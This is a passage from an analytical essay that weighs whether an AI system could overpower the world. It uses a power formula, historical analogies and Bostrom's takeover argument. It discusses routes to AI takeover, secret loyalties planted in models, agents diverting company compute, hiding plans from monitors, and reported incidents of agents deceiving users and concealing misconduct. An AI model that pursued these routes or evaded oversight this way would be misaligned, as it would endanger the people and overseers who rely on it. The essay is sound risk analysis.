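power = A^a × R^b

The exponents a and b set how much ability and resources count. A system with a power of 1 is as powerful as the rest of the world combined, so in this model a decisive strategic advantage requires a power of at least 1. Nobody has measured the exponents, and A combines six abilities into one number, which Bostrom listed them separately to avoid. The formula can therefore only illustrate what people disagree about.

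If a system has R times the resources of everyone else, it has to be R^(−b/a) times as able to make up for the difference. Suppose R is one ten-thousandth. If a and b are equal, the system has to be 10,000 times as able. If a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, it has to be only about 22 times as able (the cube root of 10,000). If a is 0.25 and b is 0.75, it has to be a trillion times as able.

Ability might also be unable to replace resources at all, just as a better crew can't make up for a ship's missing hull. Power would then be the smaller of A and R, and a system with a ten-thousandth of the resources could not win however able it was. The brilliant battery designer with no way to contact anyone is in this position.

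*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites research in which workers three standard deviations above the average were 25 times as productive as the median worker. The easier requirement, a 22-fold advantage in ability, is therefore roughly the gap between an ordinary worker and an outstanding one. Outstanding people don't take over the world, but they start with far less than a ten-thousandth of its resources. Someone with an average share has about one eight-billionth, and would have to be 2,000 times as able as everyone else, even with the exponents that favor ability.

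The exponents probably depend on the task. Proving a theorem takes little besides thinking, so success depends almost entirely on ability. Occupying a city takes people or robots in every district. If a takeover requires both kinds of task, a system can't make up for a lack of soldiers by becoming even better at proving theorems, and the ship is the better model.

Computing power also makes A and R hard to separate, because it is a resource that increases ability. In an essay for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, James Tillman argues that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they normally did in training. He thinks companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. A model like this becomes less able when it loses its computers. If a lone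 copy were only a sixth as able as the same model in its company's data center, a system that needed a 22-fold advantage would instead need one six times as large, or about 130-fold.

### Four starting positions

The table applies the formula to an AI system in four positions. It measures resources by yearly income or spending, in a world economy of $100 trillion. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's output and no company earns as much as 1%. The table uses the upper limit of a quarter for the state, and the other amounts are assumptions.

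| Starting position | What the system can use | R | Ability needed if a and b are equal | Ability needed if a = 0.75 and b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy alone online | Two rented chips, at $35,000 a year | 1 / 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion times | 1,400 times |
| Agents inside an AI company | 1% of a budget of $100 billion | 1 / 100,000 | 100,000 times | 46 times |
| An AI running a large firm | An income of $500 billion | 1 / 200 | 200 times | 6 times |
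| An AI embedded in a state | A quarter of world output | 1 / 3 | 3 times | 1.4 times |

If power is the smaller of A and R, no amount of ability is enough in any of the four positions, though the state comes close. The state has about a billion times the resources of the lone copy. Two people who agree about the exponents can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one assumes the resources of a rented server and the other assumes those of the Pentagon.

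Income is a crude measure of resources. It leaves out a state's police, courts and nuclear weapons, which no firm can legally buy. It also understates an AI company's resources if chips matter more than money. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips would have an R of 1/9 if resources were measured in chips.

A copy alone online is free to pursue its own plans, but it has to get almost everything else through the conversions described earlier. The numbers in the table are what it would need to win without those conversions.

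Agents inside an AI company have far more resources, as long as nobody notices. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems use computing power as efficiently as a brain does. Since the copies would run around the clock, they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the company's AI workforce might be anywhere from a quarter of that size to 2,500 times as large. The range is so wide mainly because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

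Agents would not need to control all of this. The ExploitGym agents ran on OpenAI's computers for days while they attacked another company, so agents could plausibly divert 1% of a company's resources. If they could use the whole $100 billion, the advantage they needed would fall from 46-fold to 10-fold.

AI researchers could also shape the models that come after them. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could tell AI researchers to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, which that generation would pass on to its successors until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. In 2025 they thought it would still be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, but they expected it to become much easier once AI did the research. AI researchers with a goal of their own could use the same method without the chief executive.

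An AI might end up running a large firm because its owners want it to. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* gives five reasons why owners might release a system or put it in charge of a corporation:

- They expect to make money, or fear losing to competitors who do it first.
- They are criminals or terrorists.
- They think it is wrong to keep the system confined.
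- They are confident that it is safe, because it seems either harmless or well-intentioned.
- They are desperate, for instance because they will otherwise die soon.

The most common reason will probably be the hope of profit. Andon Labs has already put an agent in charge of a store as an experiment, and other owners would have good reason to do the same if the store started making money.

Sotala adds that a system could control a firm without any formal authority. Suppose its official role is only to advise, but its advice has never been wrong. A manager who rejects the advice and fails may lose the job, while one who follows it and fails can blame the system, so eventually nobody rejects it. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google's strategy adviser nudges the company into increasingly questionable ways of gaining power. It also writes code that is too hard for people to understand and that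 quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world.

An adviser like this can use the firm's money only in ways that look good for the firm. It could probably get approval for a new data center, but not for a private army. It would therefore have fewer resources for a takeover than the firm's income suggests, so the 6-fold advantage in the table is too low.

An AI embedded in a state faces the smallest gap. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order. A leader could remove that check by replacing these people with AI systems that obey one person. The leader might not need to replace everyone, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

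A coup gives a plotter control of only one country. Davidson and colleagues think that a plotter who took over the country leading in AI might go on to control the rest of the world, for example by developing new weapons or stopping other countries from building advanced AI. But under the formula, a state with a quarter of the world's output would still have to make up for a threefold disadvantage in resources, and other states would have seen the coup happen.

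*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, so the AI in its scenarios usually does what the plotters want. Davidson and colleagues think that if an AI system only pretended to be loyal, a coup might succeed at first and the system might then take power from the plotters. It would not have to overthrow a government by itself, because the plotters would already have done so with its help.

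### Could the leading AI company overpower its government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* compares a private company, a project led by one government and a group of governments. It argues that the company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor the company.

Cotra thinks this protection could fail if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in ability. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, came three years before ChatGPT.

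Cotra worries that other companies' models would then be useless as a defense, and that people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. She describes two ways in which a company in this position could threaten the state:

- It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on it. If the AI's real loyalty was to the company or its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents.
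- It could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

The first is easier to believe because the government would supply the weapons, buildings and legal authority, and the company would only need to supply the AI. A company that developed its own weapons would have to build and test them somewhere, so it would again face the delays and shortages that Kaveh and Steckler describe.

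Davidson and colleagues mention in a footnote that a company might also overtake the state without breaking the law. If a company produced 1% of a country's output and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, its output would match that of the rest of the country after about 12 years. It could then buy most of what a government controls. But a government that saw this coming would have about 12 years to stop it.

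History offers some support for both sides. In 1757 Britain's East India Company, a private company, defeated the ruler of Bengal after secretly winning over one of his commanders. It went on to overpower other states with far larger armies than its own and to rule much of India. But it never overpowered the British state, which took over its territories in 1858.

The US government has already acted against a leading AI company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). This argument is close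 to Cotra's worry about double agents, and the ruling suggests that the government would not simply trust a company whose AI it used.

The most detailed estimates also give company leaders a smaller share of the risk. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes through the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company.

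These figures combine gut estimates with results from a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both conditions holding would get 11.5% instead of 23%. Because the AI in these scenarios is aligned, the estimates also leave out any AI system that takes power for itself. The more useful part is nonplus's judgment that someone who already runs a state has a better chance than someone who runs only the best AI company.

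Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety work. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would check that they did both.

The rule about sales would narrow the gap in ability but not in computing power, so a customer with a few hundred chips could still do far less with a model than the company that made it. It would also give strong hacking models to anyone who could pay. The rule about obeying the law avoids this problem, but the third party would need a way to detect secret loyalties. One reader commenting on Cotra's essay thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalize the AI companies. That would deal with the threat from chief executives but leave the head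 of government with both the army and the best AI.

### What the conquistadors started with

Very small forces have sometimes defeated very large ones. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from three such cases that an AI system might not need an overwhelming advantage.

| Leader | European force | What he took | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire of several million people, 1519–1521 | Local allies; smallpox in the later stages |
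| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca empire, from 1532 | Civil war, an epidemic and local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Important ports around the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Local allies and more support from home |

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of this. But men in armor could still die, gunpowder ran short, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left.

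Kokotajlo suggests that the missing factor was skill at strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained through experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow and, like him, took an emperor hostage. Kokotajlo infers that an AI system with a similar advantage over its opponents could win without revolutionary weapons. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, which ends with the AI advisers as the real rulers.

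In the discussion of a talk Kokotajlo gave later that year, one participant said they would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' assets that such a group could defeat a force ten times its size. The empires the conquistadors defeated were about 10,000 times their size. This is also the ratio in the first example above, which may seem to show that ability counts for much more than resources.

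But the ratio had changed completely by the decisive battle. When Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000. The two armies may have been about equal in size, so the battle is poor evidence that a few able people can defeat a huge army, though it is much better evidence that they can acquire one.

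Kokotajlo interprets it the same way in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He sees military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. He argues that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, the condition set by the formula's threshold of 1, because the conqueror can fight rivals one at a time and gain allies for the next fight with each victory.

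Keeping the resources of defeated opponents could greatly reduce the ability a system needs. Suppose the rest of the world has 10,000 times its resources, but the system can defeat an opponent with ten times as much as it has and then keep half of what the opponent had. Its own resources grow sixfold with each victory. After four victories it has 1,296 times what it started with, and its remaining opponents have less than six times as much as it does, so it can defeat them all in a fifth. If it could keep only a tenth of what each opponent had, it would need ten victories.

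With equal exponents, a tenfold advantage in ability is enough to win each of these fights, while defeating everyone at once takes a 10,000-fold advantage. But the calculation assumes that the remaining opponents don't join forces as they see others defeated, and that the defeated obey their new ruler in the next war.

Readers who drew on historians objected that the conquistadors deserve less of the credit. One, in a comment below the talk, cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Mexico's peoples were often hostile to one another and were looking for allies against the strongest local power. Tlaxcala, a city-state that fought alongside Cortés, saw the Spaniards as useful helpers in a war against the Aztecs. After the conquest, the Spaniards treated Tlaxcala better than other cities and at first governed largely through local rulers.

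If this is right, Cortés got most of his army because he arrived where tens of thousands of warriors already wanted to fight his enemy, not because he was clever. An AI system would need to find a similar opportunity, such as a government that was losing a war.

Kokotajlo's evidence that the Spaniards were more cunning also comes largely from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Stories in which a few Spaniards outwit a naive emperor suited that purpose.

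Disease is another explanation. Readers pointed to *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and *1493*, two popular books that emphasize how Old World diseases devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had held their emperor hostage and fled the capital, that it killed his allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion might hold only in periods of chaos, but dropped this condition after reading three long histories.

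Kokotajlo's reply works well for Afonso and fairly well for the siege of the Aztec capital. It works less well for Pizarro, who arrived during both an epidemic and a civil war. Disease also helps explain why the conquests lasted. Kokotajlo accepts that it later reduced native populations so much that they could not compete with the settlers who kept arriving from Europe.

The conquistadors had help from home as well. Kokotajlo describes the conquests as largely the work of private adventurers, but he grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed their claim to represent a great power to get their first audiences. Cortés was also lucky. A Spanish force twice the size of his own, in effect paid for by other Spaniards, came to arrest him, and he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. Afonso was carrying out a plan he had made with the Portuguese king. An AI system alone on a rented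 server would have no such backing, although agents inside a company or a government might.

Three successes also don't show how often such attempts failed. Asked about this at the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived. Narváez had similar weapons and plenty of experience, and they were not enough to keep his men alive, though Kokotajlo could fairly answer that Florida had no great empire to conquer.

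The Spaniards' advantage of surprise also wore off. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he failed to retake the capital and gradually lost support. By then the Spaniards had allies and a city to defend. An AI system would likewise need to turn an early advantage into a more lasting one before its opponents learned how it fought.

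### The nuclear monopoly

The conquistadors used almost every advantage they had, but the United States did not when it had both a nuclear monopoly and the world's largest economy.

The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, which may have been too few for a decisive strategic advantage. If they were enough, the case is evidence that an actor with a power of 1 or more may still not take over the world.

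On page 89 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes the United States' restraint partly to the enormous number of people that even a successful nuclear war would have killed. He thinks the country would have been much more tempted to disarm every other country if it could have done so at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. With an even greater advantage, it might have persuaded other countries to disarm voluntarily through an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity.

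Greater ability can therefore make a takeover more likely both by making it possible and by reducing the destruction it requires. A state that could win by switching off its rivals' weapons has fewer strong reasons not to try than one that could win only by destroying a hundred cities. The formula leaves out this difference because it gives both states the same power.

Some of these drawbacks might not matter to an AI system. American leaders had to consider their soldiers, voters and consciences. A system with no concern for human life would have fewer reasons to wait for a bloodless method.

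The United States may face a similar choice in space. In a podcast that Forethought released on November 10, 2026, its former researcher Avi Parrack discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. Rivals could respond to an attempt to lock them out by jamming or hacking American satellites, firing lasers at them from the ground, or striking the launch sites, which are few and in known locations.

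## What does the framework take for granted?

In his takeover argument, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that a superintelligence wants to seize power (p. 95), and he leaves its reasons for a later chapter. The argument is therefore about what an AI system could do, and it doesn't address whether a system able to dominate the world would choose to.

Proofs about ideal agents don't settle what an AI system would do. In some mathematical models of decision-making, the best strategy tends to keep options open or gain power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that these results depend on the models' assumptions, and that a trained system may not follow the best strategy.

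Even if the AI has the motive, Bostrom's argument relies on five assumptions: that intelligence brings power, that the six abilities explain the advantage, that a superintelligence would do at least as well as any plan people can imagine, that it would act as one agent, and that it could hide its preparations.

### From intelligence to power

Bostrom begins his chapter on the six abilities with humanity's rise (p. 91). He argues that people dominate the Earth mainly because their brains can do slightly more than those of other animals. This lets them pass on knowledge more efficiently, so it builds up over generations. By one estimate he cites, people now use 24% of the planet's yearly plant growth. He infers that anything much more intelligent than people could be extremely powerful.

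Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, bases an objection on brain size, arguing that much larger increases before humans appeared did not bring comparable power. A human brain is roughly three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. An elephant's is about 10,000 times as heavy as a mouse's, yet elephants have nothing like the power over mice that people have over chimpanzees.

Brain weight is a poor measure of intelligence, though, since an elephant's brain is also about three times as heavy as a person's. Davis himself says there is no useful measure of intelligence across animals. Without one, he can't conclude that the earlier gains in intelligence were larger just because the earlier gains in brain size were larger.

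A better reply to Davis is that the earlier gains came before animals could build up a culture. When a clever animal works something out, most of the discovery dies with it. Suppose each generation of a species discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed fraction, f, of everything it knows. The total then levels off at:

knowledge = 1 / (1 − f)

Raising f, the fraction of its knowledge that a species passes on, from zero to 50% only doubles the total it ends up with, from 1 unit to 2. Raising f from 90% to 99% multiplies the total by ten, from 10 units to 100. A small improvement when f is high can therefore increase the total much more than a large improvement when f is low.

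This answers Davis, but it also changes what humanity's rise is evidence for. In *Superintelligence 8*, Grace asks why we should credit general intelligence, when the important change may have been a better way of storing and communicating information. One reader lists rival explanations from research on cultural evolution, including the ability to use symbols and to share goals. Another points out that changes in intelligence don't explain the huge rise in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years.

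If power can grow greatly while brains stay about the same, it doesn't rise in proportion to intelligence. Humanity's rise suggests that crossing one threshold brought enormous power, but we can't infer from it whether there is another threshold above human intelligence.

An AI system starts with most of what people have written down, and its copies might share what they learn almost perfectly, which would put f very close to 1. But its rivals can learn from the same writing, so its advantage would have to come from learning and sharing faster than they do.

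MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to Davis's review, relies mostly on how fast a machine could think. Davis thinks running faster only saves time, because a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI answers that saving time is what matters. This is right in a contest, because opponents don't wait. But MIRI accepts that having to build something like a giant particle accelerator could still hold a fast thinker back.

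MIRI also imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. This person could conceivably become dominant, but they would have the technology as well as the knowledge. With the knowledge alone, they would first have to find metalworkers, pay them and avoid upsetting the local ruler.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) accepts that intelligence gives people extraordinary power, but questions whether it is a good strategy for surviving millions of years. This doubt bears more on whether an AI system's rule would last than on whether the system could take over, since it could take over and later destroy itself.

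### Is the conclusion in the definition?

Davis attacks the claim that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. MIRI says this claim is too strong, or trivial if "intelligence" just means a kind of power.

Bostrom uses six superpowers to explain how a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but a system that met his civilization-wide standard for research and wealth would almost have that advantage already.

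Bostrom's argument needs claims in which we can identify the advantage before we know who won. In chess, we learn nothing from the claim that winning positions lead to wins, but anyone can use thousands of past games to check the claim that an extra rook usually leads to a win.

One way to get such claims is to separate capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call intelligence a "slippery" concept and divide it into capability and power. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations even if AI becomes very capable. They may be wrong, but their division lets us ask how much power a given capability would bring.

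MIRI offers another way, by restating the case for an intelligence explosion as questions about particular abilities:

- Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves?
- How much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that can be used to improve itself?
- Will that ability improve faster and faster, or will it keep stalling?
- Will the other abilities improve along with it?
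- How long will all this take?

None of these questions depends on how a superpower is defined, and evidence could help answer all of them. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is relevant to the third question.

But all five are about how a system gets its abilities, not how far ahead it must be before it can control people who own weapons and factories. The remaining empirical claim is that a system that starts out weaker than the rest of the world could become stronger before the world stopped it.

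A defender can fairly say that the definition does no harm because "superpower" only names where the system ends up, but the argument then depends on how the system gets there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that solving technical problems is different from acting effectively when others respond. A scenario in which the AI adapts successfully to resistance needs an explanation of why it can do so, and saying that it has the strategizing superpower only repeats the claim that it can.

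### Plans nobody has thought of

On page 99, Bostrom says that any scenario people develop can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goal. If people can think of a way to take over the world, a better planner could use it or find a better one.

The reasoning is sound when people know that the plan works. In a note to a later chapter, Bostrom describes an informal experiment that Yudkowsky reported, in which one person played a confined AI and another played its gatekeeper. The person playing the AI had two hours to persuade the gatekeeper by text to release it, and succeeded in three of five cases. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence could do what a human can do, though he allows that real gatekeepers might be more determined. The sample is tiny, but in those three cases a person did persuade the gatekeeper.

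Nobody has carried out the mail-ordered DNA plan, and it may fail for lack of experiments. A plan puts an upper limit on what a better planner would need only if its steps work. For example, a 14-hour driving route from Paris to Rome shows that a better planner needs at most 14 hours, but not if the route uses a bridge that nobody has built.

A lower bound on what a planner can achieve also doesn't remove the upper bound. The drive is about 1,400 kilometers, so at 130 kilometers an hour it takes almost 11 hours, however good the planner is. In chess, a player with only a king left cannot checkmate even a beginner. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence won't adopt a plan that people can already see must fail (p. 96). That is reasonable, but a superintelligence in a bad enough position has no plan that would succeed.

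Davis complains that Bostrom treats superintelligence as virtually omnipotent. MIRI replies that Bostrom never claims this, and that people's power over chimpanzees is decisive even though it has limits. MIRI is right about what Bostrom says, but the reply "it would find a better plan" can work much like a claim of omnipotence. For example, Davis suggests putting a device inside a robot that cuts the robot's power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. He thinks the robot probably couldn't find out how the device works. A defender of Bostrom can always answer that a superintelligence would find out, and could say the same of any other safeguard.

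This may make the claim untestable, depending on how far beyond human understanding the plans are supposed to be. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable takeover plan exists for a particular system. Experts then search thoroughly and find none. The table shows the probability that person should assign afterwards.

| Chance that the experts would find a workable plan if one existed | Chance that one exists, after they find none |
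|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% |

Someone who thinks the experts had no chance of finding a plan learns nothing from the search, so it can't test the claim for them, and its failure gives them no reason to become more confident in the claim. Anyone who thinks the experts had some chance should become at least a little less worried if the search fails.

Refuting one plan doesn't refute the others, so it is more informative to look for requirements that all the plans share. Every plan needs energy, a way to affect the physical world, and some protection against people who want to switch the system off. A system that couldn't meet one of these requirements would fail even if it had plans nobody else had thought of. The lower-bound argument is a good reason not to dismiss a superintelligence because one story about it is silly, but it isn't evidence that a particular system,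 with particular resources, could win.

### One agent or many?

Bostrom argues that an AI system could avoid the internal conflicts that weaken human organizations, because its parts need not have aims of their own. These "perfectly loyal parts" would make it easier for the system to pursue a secret plan for a long time (p. 79).

On page 89 he imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five on the remaining fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the rules. A single unified agent wouldn't face this risk of infighting.

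The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AI systems can cooperate without anyone telling them to. METR found that over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. But they also duplicated one another's work, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

A secret plan may need more loyalty than this. Suppose it involves 700 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of alerting a person. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 50% (0.999^700). If each has a 1% chance, the plan will almost certainly leak. But copies of one model might all decide the same way, and if they all decided to stay silent, a large group would be much safer for the plotter.

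Agents that share the same goals can also work badly together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model and worked toward the same goals. In one task, each single agent or team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers set two targets that no program could meet at once: catch at least 95% of cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and missing a case was fatal.

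The job was done either by a single agent or by a team in which a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower on safety. A model's behavior on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

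Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, where everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often, were less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and were less likely to fix it when they did notice. After the researchers accounted for these differences, the average gap across the five models fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

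Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to change anyone's work to meet them.

The agents in these teams had no conflicting goals, so shared goals are not enough to make many copies behave like one agent. The teams did badly at protecting patients, but they would not necessarily do badly at everything. Their programs also cost less to run. An earlier study that Srinivasan and colleagues build on found that AI organizations were more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

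A power-seeking system could put one copy in charge of the whole plan. This would help its copies coordinate, but it would also give people an obvious target.

The agents in the experiment could not see one another's reasoning or conversations. Copies with a shared memory might act much more like a single agent, as Bostrom assumes. All five models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently in teams. The evidence so far supports a weaker assumption than Bostrom's, that many AI agents can pursue a common plan but waste some effort through confusion and can't rely on every agent to keep it secret.

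### Hidden preparation

The covert phase of Bostrom's takeover story depends on people not noticing the AI's plans until resistance is useless. He later calls this pattern the treacherous turn (p. 119), in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

Bostrom recognizes in a note that an AI must at some point first realize it should hide its intentions, and that it is vulnerable then because it cannot have hidden this realization in advance. If there is only one system and it improves very fast, the moment may pass before anyone looks. But if companies release new models every few months and run huge numbers of copies, there will be many such moments, and some systems will be capable enough to try to deceive people but not capable enough to succeed.

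Such systems already exist. In May 2026 METR published a review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

These failures count against the idea that people will have no warning, because they happened while people could still switch the systems off and study what they had done. Estimating how much misbehavior people are missing is harder. One method is to have two teams look for incidents separately. If one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50 different incidents, so they have probably missed about ten. But this assumes that all incidents are equally easy to find. If an AI system hid some of them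 very well, both teams would miss them and the estimate would be too low.

A fall in the number of incidents would be ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a company retrains its models and the number drops from 44 to 4. The models may behave better, or they may be better at hiding what they do. To find out which, the company would need a check that didn't depend on the same monitoring.

Bostrom allows for public failures of AI. On pages 117 and 118, he describes a future in which a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers fix the faults, the systems become more reliable, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. By then a large industry has good reasons to continue.

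The failures of 2026 don't fit that story very well, because they included deliberate misconduct by some of the most capable models, which would make it hard to conclude that smarter AI is always safer. But Bostrom may still be right that people will fix the particular fault and carry on. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

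Early failures could matter even to a system that has only its goals to hide. People willingly supply such a system with factories and computers, but failures might make them less willing, which would leave it with fewer resources even if nobody discovered a plot.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot that might be the last. Whether she is right depends partly on how long AI systems remain able to do serious harm but unable to hide it. If that stage lasts until their capability quadruples, people have two years to learn from such failures when capability doubles every year, but only two months when it doubles every month.
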